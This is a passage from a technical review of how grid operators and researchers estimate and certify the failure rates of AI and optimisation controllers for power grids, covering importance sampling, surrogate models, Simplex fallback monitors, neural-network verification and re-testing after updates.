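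The saving depends on knowing which conditions make the controller fail. Suppose the controller also fails in 1 of every 10,000 faults where the breaker works, which doubles the true probability. The testers run only about 1,000 such cases, so they have a 90% chance of seeing none of these failures and reporting half the true figure. If they do see one, it has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to 11 in 10,000, more than five times the true value. A sound method can therefore give a stable estimate that looks precise but is wrong when q samples a type of failure too rarely.

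Researchers can let a program choose q. In the cross-entropy method, the program draws a batch of scenarios, keeps the worst ones, shifts q towards them and repeats. *Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids* (2026) applies this method to the choice of faulted line and the duration of the disturbance, on a model of the western North American grid. After adapting q, the program freezes it and draws a fresh batch for the estimate, because chance failures in the runs that shaped q could distort the result. The program must also leave some chance of drawing every scenario that could really occur.

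Search results can also guide sampling. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) describes methods that look for the most probable path to a rare event, such as a cascading blackout, and then concentrate sampling around it.

When testers can measure how close each run came to failure, they can also approach failures in stages. *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events* (2025) applies one such method, subset simulation, to generators that may lose synchronism. The program simulates a batch of scenarios, keeps the fraction with the smallest stability margin and generates new scenarios that are at least as bad. It repeats this until the margin reaches zero. If each stage keeps the worst 10%, four stages reach an event with a probability of 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 scenarios per stage, of which 100 carry over from the stage before, this takes 3,700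 runs. The new scenarios resemble the ones they came from, so the estimate is less precise than it would be if the scenarios were independent.

### Replacing the simulator with a surrogate

A surrogate model is a fast approximation of a slow simulator, fitted to the simulator's results. Researchers often use a Gaussian process, which predicts the result of a new scenario from the results of similar ones. It returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near scenarios the simulator has already run and grows further away.

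The method that Moss and colleagues propose, Bayesian safety validation, uses the surrogate to choose which scenarios to simulate next. It alternates between scenarios where the prediction is most uncertain, scenarios near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and likely scenarios on the failing side. They tried different mixtures on a test problem with two separate failure regions and a known failure probability, with 90 runs each time:

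| How the program chose scenarios | Runs that failed | Error in the estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted failures only | 71% | 22% |
| Predicted boundary only | 41% | 94% |
| Most uncertain scenarios only | 4% | 4.4% |
| All three in turn | 30% | 3.6% |

The program that found the most failures gave a much worse estimate of the probability of failure than the one that found the fewest. It kept returning to failures it had already found, whereas exploring uncertain areas showed how far the failures extended.

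Moss and colleagues also tested a neural network that locates the runway in camera images as an aircraft comes in to land. A flight simulator generated the images from two inputs, the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 runs, but its estimated failure probability was 0.0058, so plain sampling would have produced about six failures in the same number of runs. The team was using the method to supplement the US aviation regulator's certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

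Because there were only two inputs, the team could evaluate the surrogate on a 500-by-500 grid. For the battery controller, which has 13 inputs, a grid with the same spacing would have more than 10^35 points, so testers would have to sample the surrogate as well. The team did not know the runway network's true failure probability, and stressed that the estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution of angles and distances.

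### How RTE studies the certification of NAZA

The French operator RTE has worked on the same problem for controllers it is already installing. NAZA (New Adaptive Zonal Automaton), which is an optimiser rather than an AI controller, relieves overloaded lines in one zone of the transmission network. Every 15 seconds it solves a model predictive control problem and can then limit wind and solar output, charge or discharge batteries, or switch lines. RTE is adding ten units a year and expects around 200 by 2035, according to *Gaussian process surrogate model to approximate power grid simulators* (Houdouin and Saludjian, 2025).

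The two RTE researchers use "certification" to mean estimating how often the controller fails, with no outside body granting approval. They count a failure when a line becomes overloaded in a scenario the controller should have been able to manage. This definition doesn't count hopeless cases against NAZA, but someone has to decide which cases are hopeless. A realistic simulation can take minutes, and there may be millions of scenarios to test. At two minutes each, a million would take almost four years on one machine.

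Many of those runs would be pointless. For example, wind and solar plants cannot overload anything when there is no wind or sun. RTE proposes using a surrogate for the obvious scenarios and running the simulator only on the rest.

Houdouin, Ruiz and colleagues first tried this in *Certification of MPC-based zonal controller security properties using accuracy-aware machine learning proxies* (2024), on an invented network with five lines and ten generating sites. Each scenario was a snapshot that specified how much renewable power was available at each site, with demand held constant. NAZA responds to recent changes in flow, which a snapshot doesn't include, so they replaced it with a simple stand-in. With a limit of 100,000 simulations, the surrogate let them cover about 125,000 scenarios, but this narrowed the confidence interval by only about a sixth. The interval was valid only if the surrogate's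 probabilities were right.

The 2025 study emulated NAZA's real decisions. The surrogate predicts y, the highest loading on any line in the zone as a fraction of its limit, so y above 1 means an overload. From the mean μ and standard deviation σ of this prediction, the program calculates the probability of an overload:

P(overload) = ½ [1 − erf((1 − μ) / (√2 σ))]

where erf is the error function, a standard function for bell curves. The program then follows a rule with a threshold β of 0.01:

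- If the probability is below 0.01, it records a success without running the simulator.
- If the probability is above 0.99, it records an overload without running the simulator.
- In between, it runs the simulator and adds the result to the surrogate's data.

In effect, the program skips the simulation only if the prediction lies at least 2.33 standard deviations from the limit. If μ is 0.80 and σ is 0.05, the prediction is four standard deviations below the limit, so the program skips the simulation. If μ is 0.95 with the same σ, the probability of an overload is 16%, so the simulator runs.

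### Why the surrogate found failures that did not exist

The rule works only if σ is accurate, and the controller can make it misleading. For example, if one solar farm feeds one line and each megawatt adds 1% to the line's loading, the loading rises linearly up to 99 megawatts. Above that, NAZA limits the farm's output and holds the loading at 99%. The loading curve therefore bends sharply at 99 megawatts, whereas a Gaussian process usually assumes a smooth curve.

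Suppose the first simulations happen to be at 20, 50 and 80 megawatts. They all lie on the straight part, so the surrogate extends the line and predicts a loading of 120% at 120 megawatts, perhaps with a σ of 3%. Under the rule, the program records an overload and skips the simulation. The true loading is 99%, but the program never corrects the mistake because it skips every simulation that could reveal it. Houdouin and Saludjian call this overconfidence.

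Their remedy is to add an extra term to σ that starts at 0.1 and shrinks by a factor of 1.2 at each step. At first, the simulator runs whenever the predicted loading is within about 23% of the limit, so the program soon finds the bend. After ten steps, the extra term has fallen to 0.016, and the surrogate can replace the simulator more often.

They compared three methods on Jalancourt, a real zone in Burgundy with 15 lines and 13 renewable plants. Each method estimated the failure probability over 2,000 scenarios. The simulated controller could always hold the lines at 99% of their limits, so the true failure probability was zero:

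| Method | Simulator runs | Estimated failure probability | False failures this implies in 2,000 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios spread evenly over each input | 130 | 0.081 ± 0.012 | 162 |
| Bayesian safety validation | 130 | 0.009 ± 0.004 | 18 |
| Surrogate with extra uncertainty | about 206 | 0.003 ± 0.001 | 6 |

None of the three ranges includes zero. The first two methods trained a surrogate on a fixed number of runs and then relied on it completely, while the third could return to the simulator whenever a prediction was uncertain. The test was also demanding. Whenever NAZA acted, the final loading was only 1% below the limit, so a surrogate error of slightly more than 1% was enough to make a success look like a failure.

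Because the controller never failed, 130 plain random runs would have given a 95% upper bound of 0.023, well below the first method's estimate of 0.081. With 206 runs, the bound would have been 0.014. The third method's estimate of 0.003 is lower, but it is not a bound and has no guarantee. Running the simulator for all 2,000 scenarios would have given a bound of 0.0015, which is better than any of the three estimates.

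The errors made a perfect controller look unreliable, which is the safer kind of error, but the same mechanism can hide failures. If the battery was charged in every early simulation, the surrogate could confidently predict success in cases where the battery is empty, and the program would skip those simulations too.

The study provides little evidence of NAZA's own reliability. The simulator multiplied plant outputs by fixed factors to get line flows, and a controller with an accurate model of such a network is very unlikely to miss its target. The simulations included no faults, delays or false measurements. Houdouin and Saludjian acknowledge that they have only succeeded with simple, fast simulators, which don't need a surrogate, and leave realistic ones to future work. A learned controller would probably be harder to approximate, since the function computed by a large neural network can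 have millions of bends.

### What a surrogate can guarantee

Bousquet reviewed such methods at EDF, the French electricity company, in *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (2024), and concludes that most lack the guarantees a certification authority would expect. Many have a proof that the estimate approaches the true value as the number of runs grows without limit, but this is little help when only 200 runs are possible. Bousquet argues for an upper bound that is almost certainly above the true probability but of a similar size.

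One way to get such a bound is to use a known direction of effect. If more solar output always means a higher line loading, one safe simulation shows that every scenario with less output at every site is also safe. This works well with few inputs. In a test problem with a true probability of 5 in 10,000, the gap between the upper and lower bounds after 200 steps was 4% of the true value with two inputs, but more than eight times the true value with four, and Jalancourt has 13 inputs. On a real grid, the direction of the effect may also vary, because power from one plant can offset the flow from another.

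Testers can also make the surrogate pessimistic by comparing it with the simulator on n new scenarios and shifting all its predictions by the worst error they find. By the same formula as for clean runs, they can then say with 95% confidence that a larger error occurs in fewer than about 3/n of scenarios. To guarantee a probability below 1 in 10,000, they would again need about 30,000 simulator runs, so using the surrogate would not reduce the number of runs.

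It is safer to use the surrogate only to choose which scenarios to test, and the simulator to determine which of them end in failure. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by the certification company DNV, describes a workflow of this kind, which finds the likely failure region, concentrates the tests there using importance sampling, and then certifies the resulting probability statistically. If the surrogate points to the wrong region, the estimate becomes less precise, but every outcome counted still comes from the simulator.

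### The number depends on the assumed scenarios

Every method described so far estimates a probability for one particular distribution of scenarios. Suppose a controller fails in 1 of 100,000 scenarios when all lines are in service, and in 1 of 200 when a certain line is out for maintenance. If the line is out in 1% of scenarios, the overall failure probability is

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00006

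or about 1 in 17,000, which meets a target of 1 in 10,000. During a season of heavy maintenance, the line might be out 10% of the time. The failure probability would then be about 1 in 2,000, although neither the controller nor the simulator has changed.

Testers can reduce this problem by reporting a failure rate for each type of condition as well as the total. A utility can then weight those rates by how often each type occurs on its own grid. If the testers used importance sampling, the utility only has to recalculate the sample weights. Neither method can provide a failure rate for conditions that the testers never simulated.

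The controller can also change the distribution. RTE developed NAZA partly to avoid limiting renewable output too cautiously. If operators rely on it and let more power flow, lines will run close to their limits more often, and scenarios that were rare in the historical data will become common. Similarly, if a controller discharges a battery every evening, the battery will be empty during late-evening faults more often than it was in past records. Testers can capture the battery's effect by running the controller for several simulated days before the disturbance, so that its own actions determine the starting state. Changes in how people use the grid are harder to simulate in advance.

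### Random audits in service

*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, EPRI, 2026) measures how much damage such a shift can do in a routine control-room task. After a controller proposes new settings for the grid, operators want to know whether the loss of any single line would overload another. Running a full power flow calculation for every loss is slow, so operators usually use a quick linear approximation to choose which ones to skip.

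One way to certify this shortcut is to use past data to find a threshold score below which few outages cause an overload, and then skip every outage below it. Manoharan allowed at most 15% of the skipped outages to cause an overload. As conditions became more stressed, this limit held on the 300-bus test grid, but on two others between 50% and 86% of the skipped outages caused an overload. Updating the threshold during operation did not solve the problem. For a group of outages under stressed conditions on the largest grid, all of which caused overloads, the approximation predicted no overload in 97% of cases, so no threshold could separate safe outages from dangerous ones.

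Manoharan's alternative, audited selective verification, uses the approximation only to save work:

1. The program scores every possible outage with the linear approximation.
2. It picks a random sample of outages, regardless of their scores, and runs a full power flow calculation for each.
3. Starting with the strictest threshold, it uses the sample to calculate an upper bound on the share of overloads among outages below the threshold. It raises the threshold for as long as the bound stays within the budget.
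4. It runs the full calculation for every outage above the final threshold and skips the others.

The program repeats this whenever the controller proposes new settings, so the sample always comes from current conditions. A poor approximation leads to more full calculations but does not invalidate the bound. The table compares the method with common alternatives on the largest grid, which has 1,354 buses, under stressed conditions:

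| Method | Skipped outages that cause an overload | Outages with a full calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear approximation | 33.5% | 1% |
| The same with a 10% safety margin | 33.6% | 1% |
| Threshold from past data | 67.1% | 0% |
| Highest scores, same number of calculations as the audit | 6.8% | 47% |
| Audited selective verification | 1.1% | 47% |

Manoharan also tested a shift caused by a controller. On the 300-bus grid, a controller that minimised cost without regard to N-1 replaced a more traditional way of sharing output among power plants. With the same demand, the share of outages that would cause an overload rose from 30% to 61%. The certificate based on the old operating method now let through 16.6%, above the 15% budget. The audited method kept the figure at 4.3% but required full calculations for 84% of the outages.

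The guarantee is looser than the N-1 rule. It limits the share of bad outages among those skipped, with 90% confidence in these tests, but any particular skipped outage may still be dangerous. The minimum sample follows the same formula as for clean runs, so it grows quickly as the budget is tightened. With 90% confidence and no overloads in the sample, the program needs 15 audited outages for a budget of 15%, 45 for 5% and 230 for 1%. The 118-bus grid has only 173 lines that can fail, so at 1% the program has to check them all. A target of 1 in 10,000 would require about 23,000 audited outages, far more than are possible on any of the three grids at one moment.

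The method also covers only overloads, not voltage or stability, and assumes the full power flow calculation is correct. The cost-minimising controller in the experiment was an optimiser, and Manoharan leaves testing a trained controller to future work.

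## Fallback controllers and mathematical proofs

Random sampling cannot rule out every dangerous scenario, so some researchers want mathematical proof that a controller stays within its limits. Such proofs are hard to obtain for a large neural network acting on a large grid. Engineers can instead prove properties of a simpler controller and let it take over when the neural network's actions become risky.

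### The case for proof

Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, argues that "probably safe" is not good enough for a power grid. David Dalrymple runs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and has three objections to relying on tests:

- Tests cover a tiny fraction of what can happen. A controller that coped with equipment failures in many kinds of weather might still fail when a transformer overheats in an unexpected heatwave just as clouds cut solar output.
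- Developers tend to patch the failures that tests reveal. A rule that stops the controller from shutting down a power plant at times of high demand could also block a necessary emergency shutdown.
- Tests show how a system behaved in the tested conditions and guarantee nothing about the others.

Under Dalrymple's proposal, experts would turn requirements such as a minimum voltage into equations. An AI system would then produce a controller together with a proof that it satisfies them, and a separate program would check the proof before anyone installed the controller. Some power engineers share the concern that testing is not enough. An article in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2022) calls it naive to hope that random samples capture a neural network's behaviour over its whole range of inputs.

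The point about coverage is strong. In the town with two lines, random sampling would almost certainly miss the three-part failure, but a proof covering every combination of faults would have to include it. The third objection goes too far, because enough runs without a failure do put an upper bound on the failure probability for the assumed scenarios. Dalrymple's own example of good practice is also a probability: a nuclear safety target of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dangerous failure per year.

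Dalrymple acknowledges that a proof's guarantee holds only while the real grid matches the mathematical model. A proof based on the planning models used before the Blue Cut fire could have been mathematically correct and still wrong about California's grid. Dalrymple therefore wants operators to keep checking the model's assumptions while the controller is in service. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise treats testing, proof and monitoring as complementary, since none is sufficient alone.

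### The Simplex arrangement

The usual way to combine a learned controller with a proven one is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. It has a main controller, a fallback controller and a monitor that decides which of them acts. In each control period:

1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts what the grid could do during the next period if it applies that action.
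3. If the grid stays within its limits and ends the period in a state from which the fallback could still keep it safe, the monitor lets the action through.
4. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.
5. The monitor returns control to the main controller once the grid has enough margin again.

Step 3 checks for more than an immediate breach because the grid can be within its limits but already in a state that the fallback cannot handle. For example, voltage may be rising too fast for the fallback to stop it in time. If the grid starts in a state that the fallback can handle, and every period ends in another such state, the grid stays safe indefinitely.

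The proof assumes nothing about the main controller, so it holds even if that controller is a neural network that nobody understands or is later retrained. This is useful for the grid because, as *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) points out, operators may be unable to verify every new controller and manufacturers may refuse to disclose how theirs work.

### Barrier certificates

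The monitor needs a quick way to tell which states the fallback can handle. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, use a barrier certificate, a function h of the grid's state x that is negative in every unsafe state and cannot cross zero while the fallback is in control. To prove the second property, engineers show that under the fallback

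dh/dt ≥ −σ(h)

where σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. While h is well above zero, it may fall quickly. The closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all.

A one-variable example shows how this works. Damare and colleagues give a simple model of an inverter under voltage droop control, in which voltage drifts back towards its reference but reactive power can push it away. If e is the voltage's rise above the reference, in percent, and d is the push, then with time in seconds

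de/dt = −e + d

Suppose the voltage may rise by at most 3%. A natural choice is h = 3 − e, which is positive below the limit and negative above it. Its rate of change is dh/dt = e − d. With σ(h) = h, the condition becomes

e − d ≥ −(3 − e)

which simplifies to d ≤ 3. The fallback therefore never lets the voltage cross the limit, from any safe starting point, as long as the push never exceeds 3. One line of algebra covers infinitely many voltages. A similar function covers the lower limit.

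Now suppose d never exceeds 2 and a faulty main controller raises the voltage by 4 percentage points per second. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. At e = 2.4, it predicts 2.8 and lets the action through. At 2.8, it predicts 3.2 and switches to the fallback, which immediately starts to lower the voltage.

Finding h is much harder for a system with many variables. Damare and colleagues used an optimisation program that searches for suitable polynomials. Other researchers train a neural network to serve as h, but someone then has to verify that network too. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) notes that an unverified barrier function does not guarantee correctness.

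### A neural controller on a simulated microgrid

Damare and colleagues tested the arrangement on a microgrid, a small network that can run connected to the main grid or as an island. Theirs had solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning controlled the solar inverter's voltage, with a conventional droop controller as the fallback. The voltage had to stay within 3% of 480 volts. The microgrid and the monitor ran on RTDS, a commercial real-time grid simulator, with a control period of 3.2 milliseconds.

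The neural controller brought the voltage to its target faster than the fallback did, averaged over 100 runs for each configuration, and the monitor never had to intervene in those runs. The team then used an attack program to look for slightly altered starting states that would make the network take a dangerous action:

| Microgrid configuration | Time to reach target, neural controller | Time to reach target, droop controller | Dangerous states found from 100,000 starts |
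|---|---|---|---|
| Connected to the main grid, solar only | 67.5 ms | 102.3 ms | 8 |
| Island with solar and diesel | 76.8 ms | 108.8 ms | 6 |
| Island with solar, diesel and battery | 81.1 ms | 115.7 ms | 5 |

All 19 states led to a voltage breach when the neural controller ran alone, and none did when the monitor could switch to the fallback. Ordinary testing had missed the problem, so these few cases are better evidence for a proven fallback than the settling times are.

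A monitor that switches to the fallback too early loses the benefit of the better controller. To check for this, the team replaced the neural network with a dummy that steadily raised the voltage. The limit was 494.4 volts, and the monitor switched at 492.1 volts on average, about three control periods before the voltage would have exceeded the limit.

The proof used a simplified model that ignored the dynamics of the lines. In the grid-connected configuration, the model's voltage differed from the RTDS simulation's by at most 0.4 volts, well within the 2.3-volt margin at which the monitor switched, but this compares one simulation with another. The reported runs included the sudden loss of the diesel generator and battery but no short circuit, and the battery never changed between charging and discharging during a run. The team left noise and other uncertainty to future work.

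### Verifying the network itself

Neural-network verification tries to prove properties of the main controller directly. A verifier takes a region of inputs and calculates bounds that the network's output cannot exceed for any input in that region.

Consider a tiny network that decides how many megawatts a battery should discharge when a line is overloaded by x megawatts:

u = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 40)

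An engineer wants to prove that u never exceeds 50 for any x between −20 and 60. Over this range, the first term lies between 0 and 60 and the second between 0 and 20. Treating them separately gives an upper bound of 60, which proves nothing. The verifier therefore splits the range:

| Range of x | First term | Second term | Bounds on u |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 to 40 | 0 to 40 | 0 | 0 to 40 |
| 40 to 50 | 40 to 50 | 0 to 10 | 30 to 50 |
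| 50 to 60 | 50 to 60 | 10 to 20 | 30 to 50 |

The three rows prove the claim for every x in the range, including the values nobody tested. The true maximum is 40, so the bound is valid but loose.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, also alternates between bounding and splitting. It uses sloping lines as bounds, which are tighter than fixed intervals, and can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). If a large network needs too many pieces, the verifier can return "unknown" instead of "true" or "false", according to *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026). A certifier cannot treat "unknown" as a pass.

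### What verification has achieved on power networks

Most of this work concerns networks that imitate optimal power flow, the calculation that finds the cheapest generator outputs that respect a grid's limits. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained networks for grids with 57 to 793 buses. They trained some in the ordinary way and others with a penalty based on a bound on the worst possible violation, which they calculated during training. They then used α,β-CROWN to find the smallest upper bound it could prove on a network's violations when each load can vary between 60% and 100% of its nominal value.

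The results for voltage, as a percentage of nominal, show how far apart tests and proofs can be. These networks predict the voltage at every bus:

| Grid | Largest violation in 5,000 tests, penalised network | Proven maximum, penalised network | Proven maximum, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0% | 13% | 344% |
| 118 buses | 2% | 38% | 132% |
| 300 buses | 8% | 37% | 273% |
| 793 buses | 5% | 35% | 5,300% |

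A bound of 5,300% mostly reflects loose calculations. The verifier had 100 to 300 seconds for each search and often ran out of time. Even for the penalised networks, the gap between 5% and 35% could mean that tests missed a serious failure or that the bound is too high, but these figures do not show which. Either way, a proven maximum of 35% does not help an operator who has to keep voltage within 5%.

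The best result was for line flows on the 57-bus grid, where the team proved that the penalised network's predicted voltages never imply an overload. For the larger grids, the proven maximum overload was not zero, but it was at most one-seventh of the maximum with ordinary training.

These proofs also do not establish how the physical grid would behave. The loads implied by the predicted voltages differ from the actual loads, by an average of about 15% per bus for active power on the 793-bus grid. If operators sent the corresponding settings to the generators, the grid would settle at voltages other than the ones in the proof. Giraud and colleagues also trained networks that predict only generator settings, which avoids the mismatch. But a conventional solver must then calculate the remaining voltages and flows, and the verifier could not include that solver. Both kinds of network predict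 a single steady state, so the proofs do not cover a controller acting repeatedly in closed loop.

Larger grids are harder to verify. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) uses formal proofs for small systems and sampling for medium-sized ones. Its rationale is that success at both makes a guarantee for the medium-sized systems almost certain, which may be a reasonable engineering judgement but is not a proof.

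Verifiers can also be wrong. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and a set of benchmarks that included an optimal power flow network. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems and had one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while the tool in fourth place had 94 such results. The organisers eventually want to require tools to output proofs that other software can check, which would be closer to what Dalrymple proposes. Until then, a certifier should run at least two independently written verifiers.

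### Completion certificates: close to optimal, but not necessarily safe

A "certificate" can also concern a controller's performance rather than its safety. Chertkov (2026) asks, in *How suboptimal is my stochastic network controller allowed to be?*, how much better any controller could do than the one already installed. The setting is a grid that suddenly loses a large load, such as an AI data centre, while power fluctuates randomly at every bus.

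Each controller gets a score (lower is better) that combines how far the grid strays from its new balance with how much control effort the generators use. Simulation gives the installed controller's score. The best possible score is too hard to compute, so Chertkov adds imaginary controls wherever the random fluctuations act. This "completed" problem has an exact solution, and since extra controls can only help, its score is a lower bound for any real controller. The installed controller's score can therefore improve by at most the gap between the two.

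Chertkov applied this to a simple generator controller on the 39-bus and 118-bus systems, after losses of 2,724.5 and 656.6 megawatts of load:

| Random fluctuations | Weight on generator effort | Possible improvement, 39 buses | Possible improvement, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal at every bus | Same for all generators | At most 7.5% | At most 2.8% |
| Larger at busier buses | Same for all generators | At most 32.5% | At most 39.1% |
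| Larger at busier buses | Lower where fluctuations are larger | At most 3.5% | At most 1.2% |

Changing the weights changes the definition of cost, so the third row does not describe a better controller for the problem in the second row. Chertkov notes that the 39.1% could result from either a poor controller or a loose bound.

None of these figures puts an upper limit on the chance of a dangerous event. In the 118-bus case with a gap of 2.8%, the voltage angle across at least one line exceeded 90 degrees within three seconds in 29% of the simulated runs. Beyond 90 degrees, a larger angle transfers less power, and the two ends of the line may lose synchronism. A controller can be nearly optimal and still allow frequent crossings if the scenario is so severe that no controller could do much better. Chertkov reports the crossing probabilities separately and states that they are not certified.

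The certificates also apply to a heavily simplified grid with lossless lines, fixed voltages, and no protection, turbine governors or limits on the controls' energy. Chertkov multiplied the power flows by four to create stress and assumed that fluctuations at different buses are independent. The lower bound is exact in theory, but its numerical values are estimates from random simulations. A rigorous confidence bound exists, but in the hardest case it is too loose to be useful.

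### What testers still have to check

A proven fallback makes testing easier because testers can concentrate on a simple controller and a switching rule. They still have to test the assumptions behind the proof.

Corrupted inputs can cause errors in the monitor as well as the main controller. In the one-variable example, if the sensor reads 0.5 points low, the monitor receives a reading of 2.4% when the voltage is really 2.9%, and allows an action that raises the voltage to 3.3%. Engineers can allow for a known maximum error by switching to the fallback controller earlier. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) calculates how far frequency might exceed its limit, given errors in the frequency estimate and the filter's own response time. But during the Blue Cut fire, frequency readings were wrong by almost 3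 Hz, far more than a designer would normally allow for. Testers should therefore feed recorded faults into the monitor and check whether it shares a sensor with the main controller, since one bad sensor could then make both fail.

Switching also takes time. If the fallback in the example takes over one period late, the faulty action continues from 2.8% to 3.2% and breaches the limit. A monitor that looks two periods ahead would switch at 2.4% and avoid the breach. In the microgrid, the monitor switched only about 9 milliseconds before a breach would have occurred. A message round trip between the simulator and the neural controller, which ran on an off-campus computer, took 4.3 milliseconds. The monitor was inside the simulator, so the experiment did not test a delay between the monitor and the inverter. A hardware-in-the-loop test could measure that delay.

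Errors in grid models affect proofs as much as simulations. The example assumes that the push d never exceeds 3. If a line outage raises it to 4, the fallback lets the voltage settle 4% above the reference, although the algebra is still correct. Testers can look for such errors by running the fallback alone in an independently built simulator, starting from states where h is close to zero, with different lines out of service. After deployment, operators can compare the measured push with the assumed maximum.

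Repeated switching is a problem even if every switch is safe. In the microgrid, the fallback returned control after roughly 0.02 to 0.06 seconds. If the main controller kept making the same error, control could pass back and forth many times a second, wearing out equipment or reinforcing an oscillation that the proof does not cover. *Grid-Forming Control with Assignable Voltage Regulation Guarantees and Safety-Critical Current Limiting* (2026) proves, under an additional assumption, that a current-limiting filter on one inverter activates only finitely many times. A simpler protection is to keep the fallback in control after, say, three switches in a minute, until an engineer has found the cause.

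Simultaneous switching by many controllers is harder to rule out. A single fault can reach hundreds of monitors at once, and a response that is safe for one controller may not be safe when all of them make it. If the fallback for a 5-megawatt battery is to stop discharging, 200 such batteries could withdraw 1,000 megawatts within a second, nearly as much as the grid lost in the Blue Cut fire. Droop fallbacks can also destabilise each other, like the four voltage controllers that were stable alone but diverged together. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese address part of this problem with filters that approximate a centrally coordinated filter using only local measurements at each inverter. They tested these filters in an EMT simulation of the 39-bus system. For other designs, testers can force every fallback in a simulated region to take over in the same control period, even if no scenario on their list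 would trigger them all.

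## Updates, re-testing and approval

A certificate covers one controller on one grid, and both change. A supplier may retrain the controller's neural network every month, while new lines and power plants alter the grid. Either change can invalidate test results. Someone therefore has to notice the change, decide which tests to repeat, and have the authority to suspend approval until those tests are complete.

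### What a certificate should name

An inverter's certificate identifies a design and its software. This is too little for an AI controller, because two units with the same software can load different weights, the learned parameters that determine a network's response. A fuller certificate for a substation battery controller might have these entries:

| Item | Example | Change it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
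| Model version | Fingerprint of the weights file, and versions of the software that prepares inputs and limits outputs | Retraining or a software update |
| Training data | Measurements from 40 feeders, 2021 to 2025, and the simulator used | Conditions unlike those in training |
| Operating range | Load of 20 to 140 megawatts, grid reactance X of at most 0.2 | Growth in load or a weaker grid |
| Grid model | The operator's planning model of March 2026 | A new line or power plant |
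| Scenario set | 30,000 scenarios, with the assumed probability of each disturbance | Disturbances becoming more common |

The fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the code, so a utility can check every night that a unit still contains the approved network, but the code does not show whether a change matters.

Testers need the entry on training data to avoid cases the network has already learned from, and operators need it to judge whether current conditions still resemble those in training.

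A monitor can compare live measurements with the operating range and switch to the fallback controller when any of them falls outside it. Checking each input against its own limits is easy but misses unusual combinations. A load of 130 megawatts and solar output of 50 megawatts may each be within range even if the training data never contained the two together.

A controller that learns in service gets a new fingerprint every time its weights change. A certifier could require the supplier to freeze and test each version before it goes live. It could instead certify only the fixed limits around the controller and treat everything the network does within them as untested.

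### New weights

Retraining invalidates every result that depends on the neural network's decisions, so the count of clean runs restarts at zero. The insulation tests remain valid. The measured time from input to action also remains valid if the new neural network is the same size and runs on the same processor.

The fallback's proof also holds, but a worse network may trigger the fallback more often. Testers should therefore run the old and new weights through the same scenarios and compare how often the monitor intervenes. The supplier should keep the old version ready to reinstall, since it is the only one with a service record.

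### A vendor's software update

An update can change a controller's behaviour without changing its weights, for example by averaging a measurement over five seconds instead of one. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes changes that may never go through a utility's change process, such as a vendor turning on a new feature in a product the utility approved two years earlier, or an employee connecting an approved tool to a new data source.

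Routine firmware updates can also reset an inverter plant's site-specific settings to the factory defaults. *Periodic Tests and Verification* (Matevosyan, 2025) advises plant owners to check that this does not happen. Default settings contributed to the generation losses during the Blue Cut fire.

If an update leaves the controller's weights unchanged, testers can often avoid repeating the simulations. They feed the saved inputs from each earlier run into the updated software and compare its actions with the saved ones. If every action and its timing match, the simulated grid would have evolved in the same way, so the earlier result still holds. If the actions first differ at second 20, testers rerun the scenario from there. This saves little simulation time after retraining, because new weights change almost every action slightly.

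### A new line or power plant nearby

A change to the grid can invalidate the evidence even though nobody has touched the controller. Take the earlier voltage controller with a gain k of 10, which moves halfway to its target at each step. Where the grid's reactance X is 0.2, each step multiplies the error by

1 − 0.5 × (1 + 10 × 0.2) = −0.5

and the voltage settles. A solar plant then connects at the same point with an identical controller. The combined gain is 20, the multiplier becomes 1 − 0.5 × (1 + 20 × 0.2) = −1.5, and the voltage diverges. A new parallel line that halved X to 0.1 would make the pair stable again, but only while that line was in service.

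The grid operator studies each large plant before it connects, and could re-test nearby certified controllers as part of that study. The operator would need a working copy of each controller and a rule on whether the new plant's owner or the controller's owner pays for the re-test.

The three changes affect the evidence differently:

| Evidence | New weights | Vendor's software update | New line or plant |
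|---|---|---|---|
| Insulation and surge tests | Valid | Valid if the hardware is the same | Valid |
| Time from input to action | Valid for a network of the same size | Repeat | Valid for a frozen network |
| Simulated stress scenarios | Repeat | Repeat where replayed actions differ | Repeat |
| Failure probability | Estimate again | Valid if all replayed actions match | Estimate again |
| Proof for the fallback | Valid | Check if the update affects the monitor or fallback | Check the assumptions about the grid |
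| Grid model's match with measurements | Valid | Valid for the rest of the grid | Repeat |

### Existing rules for changes

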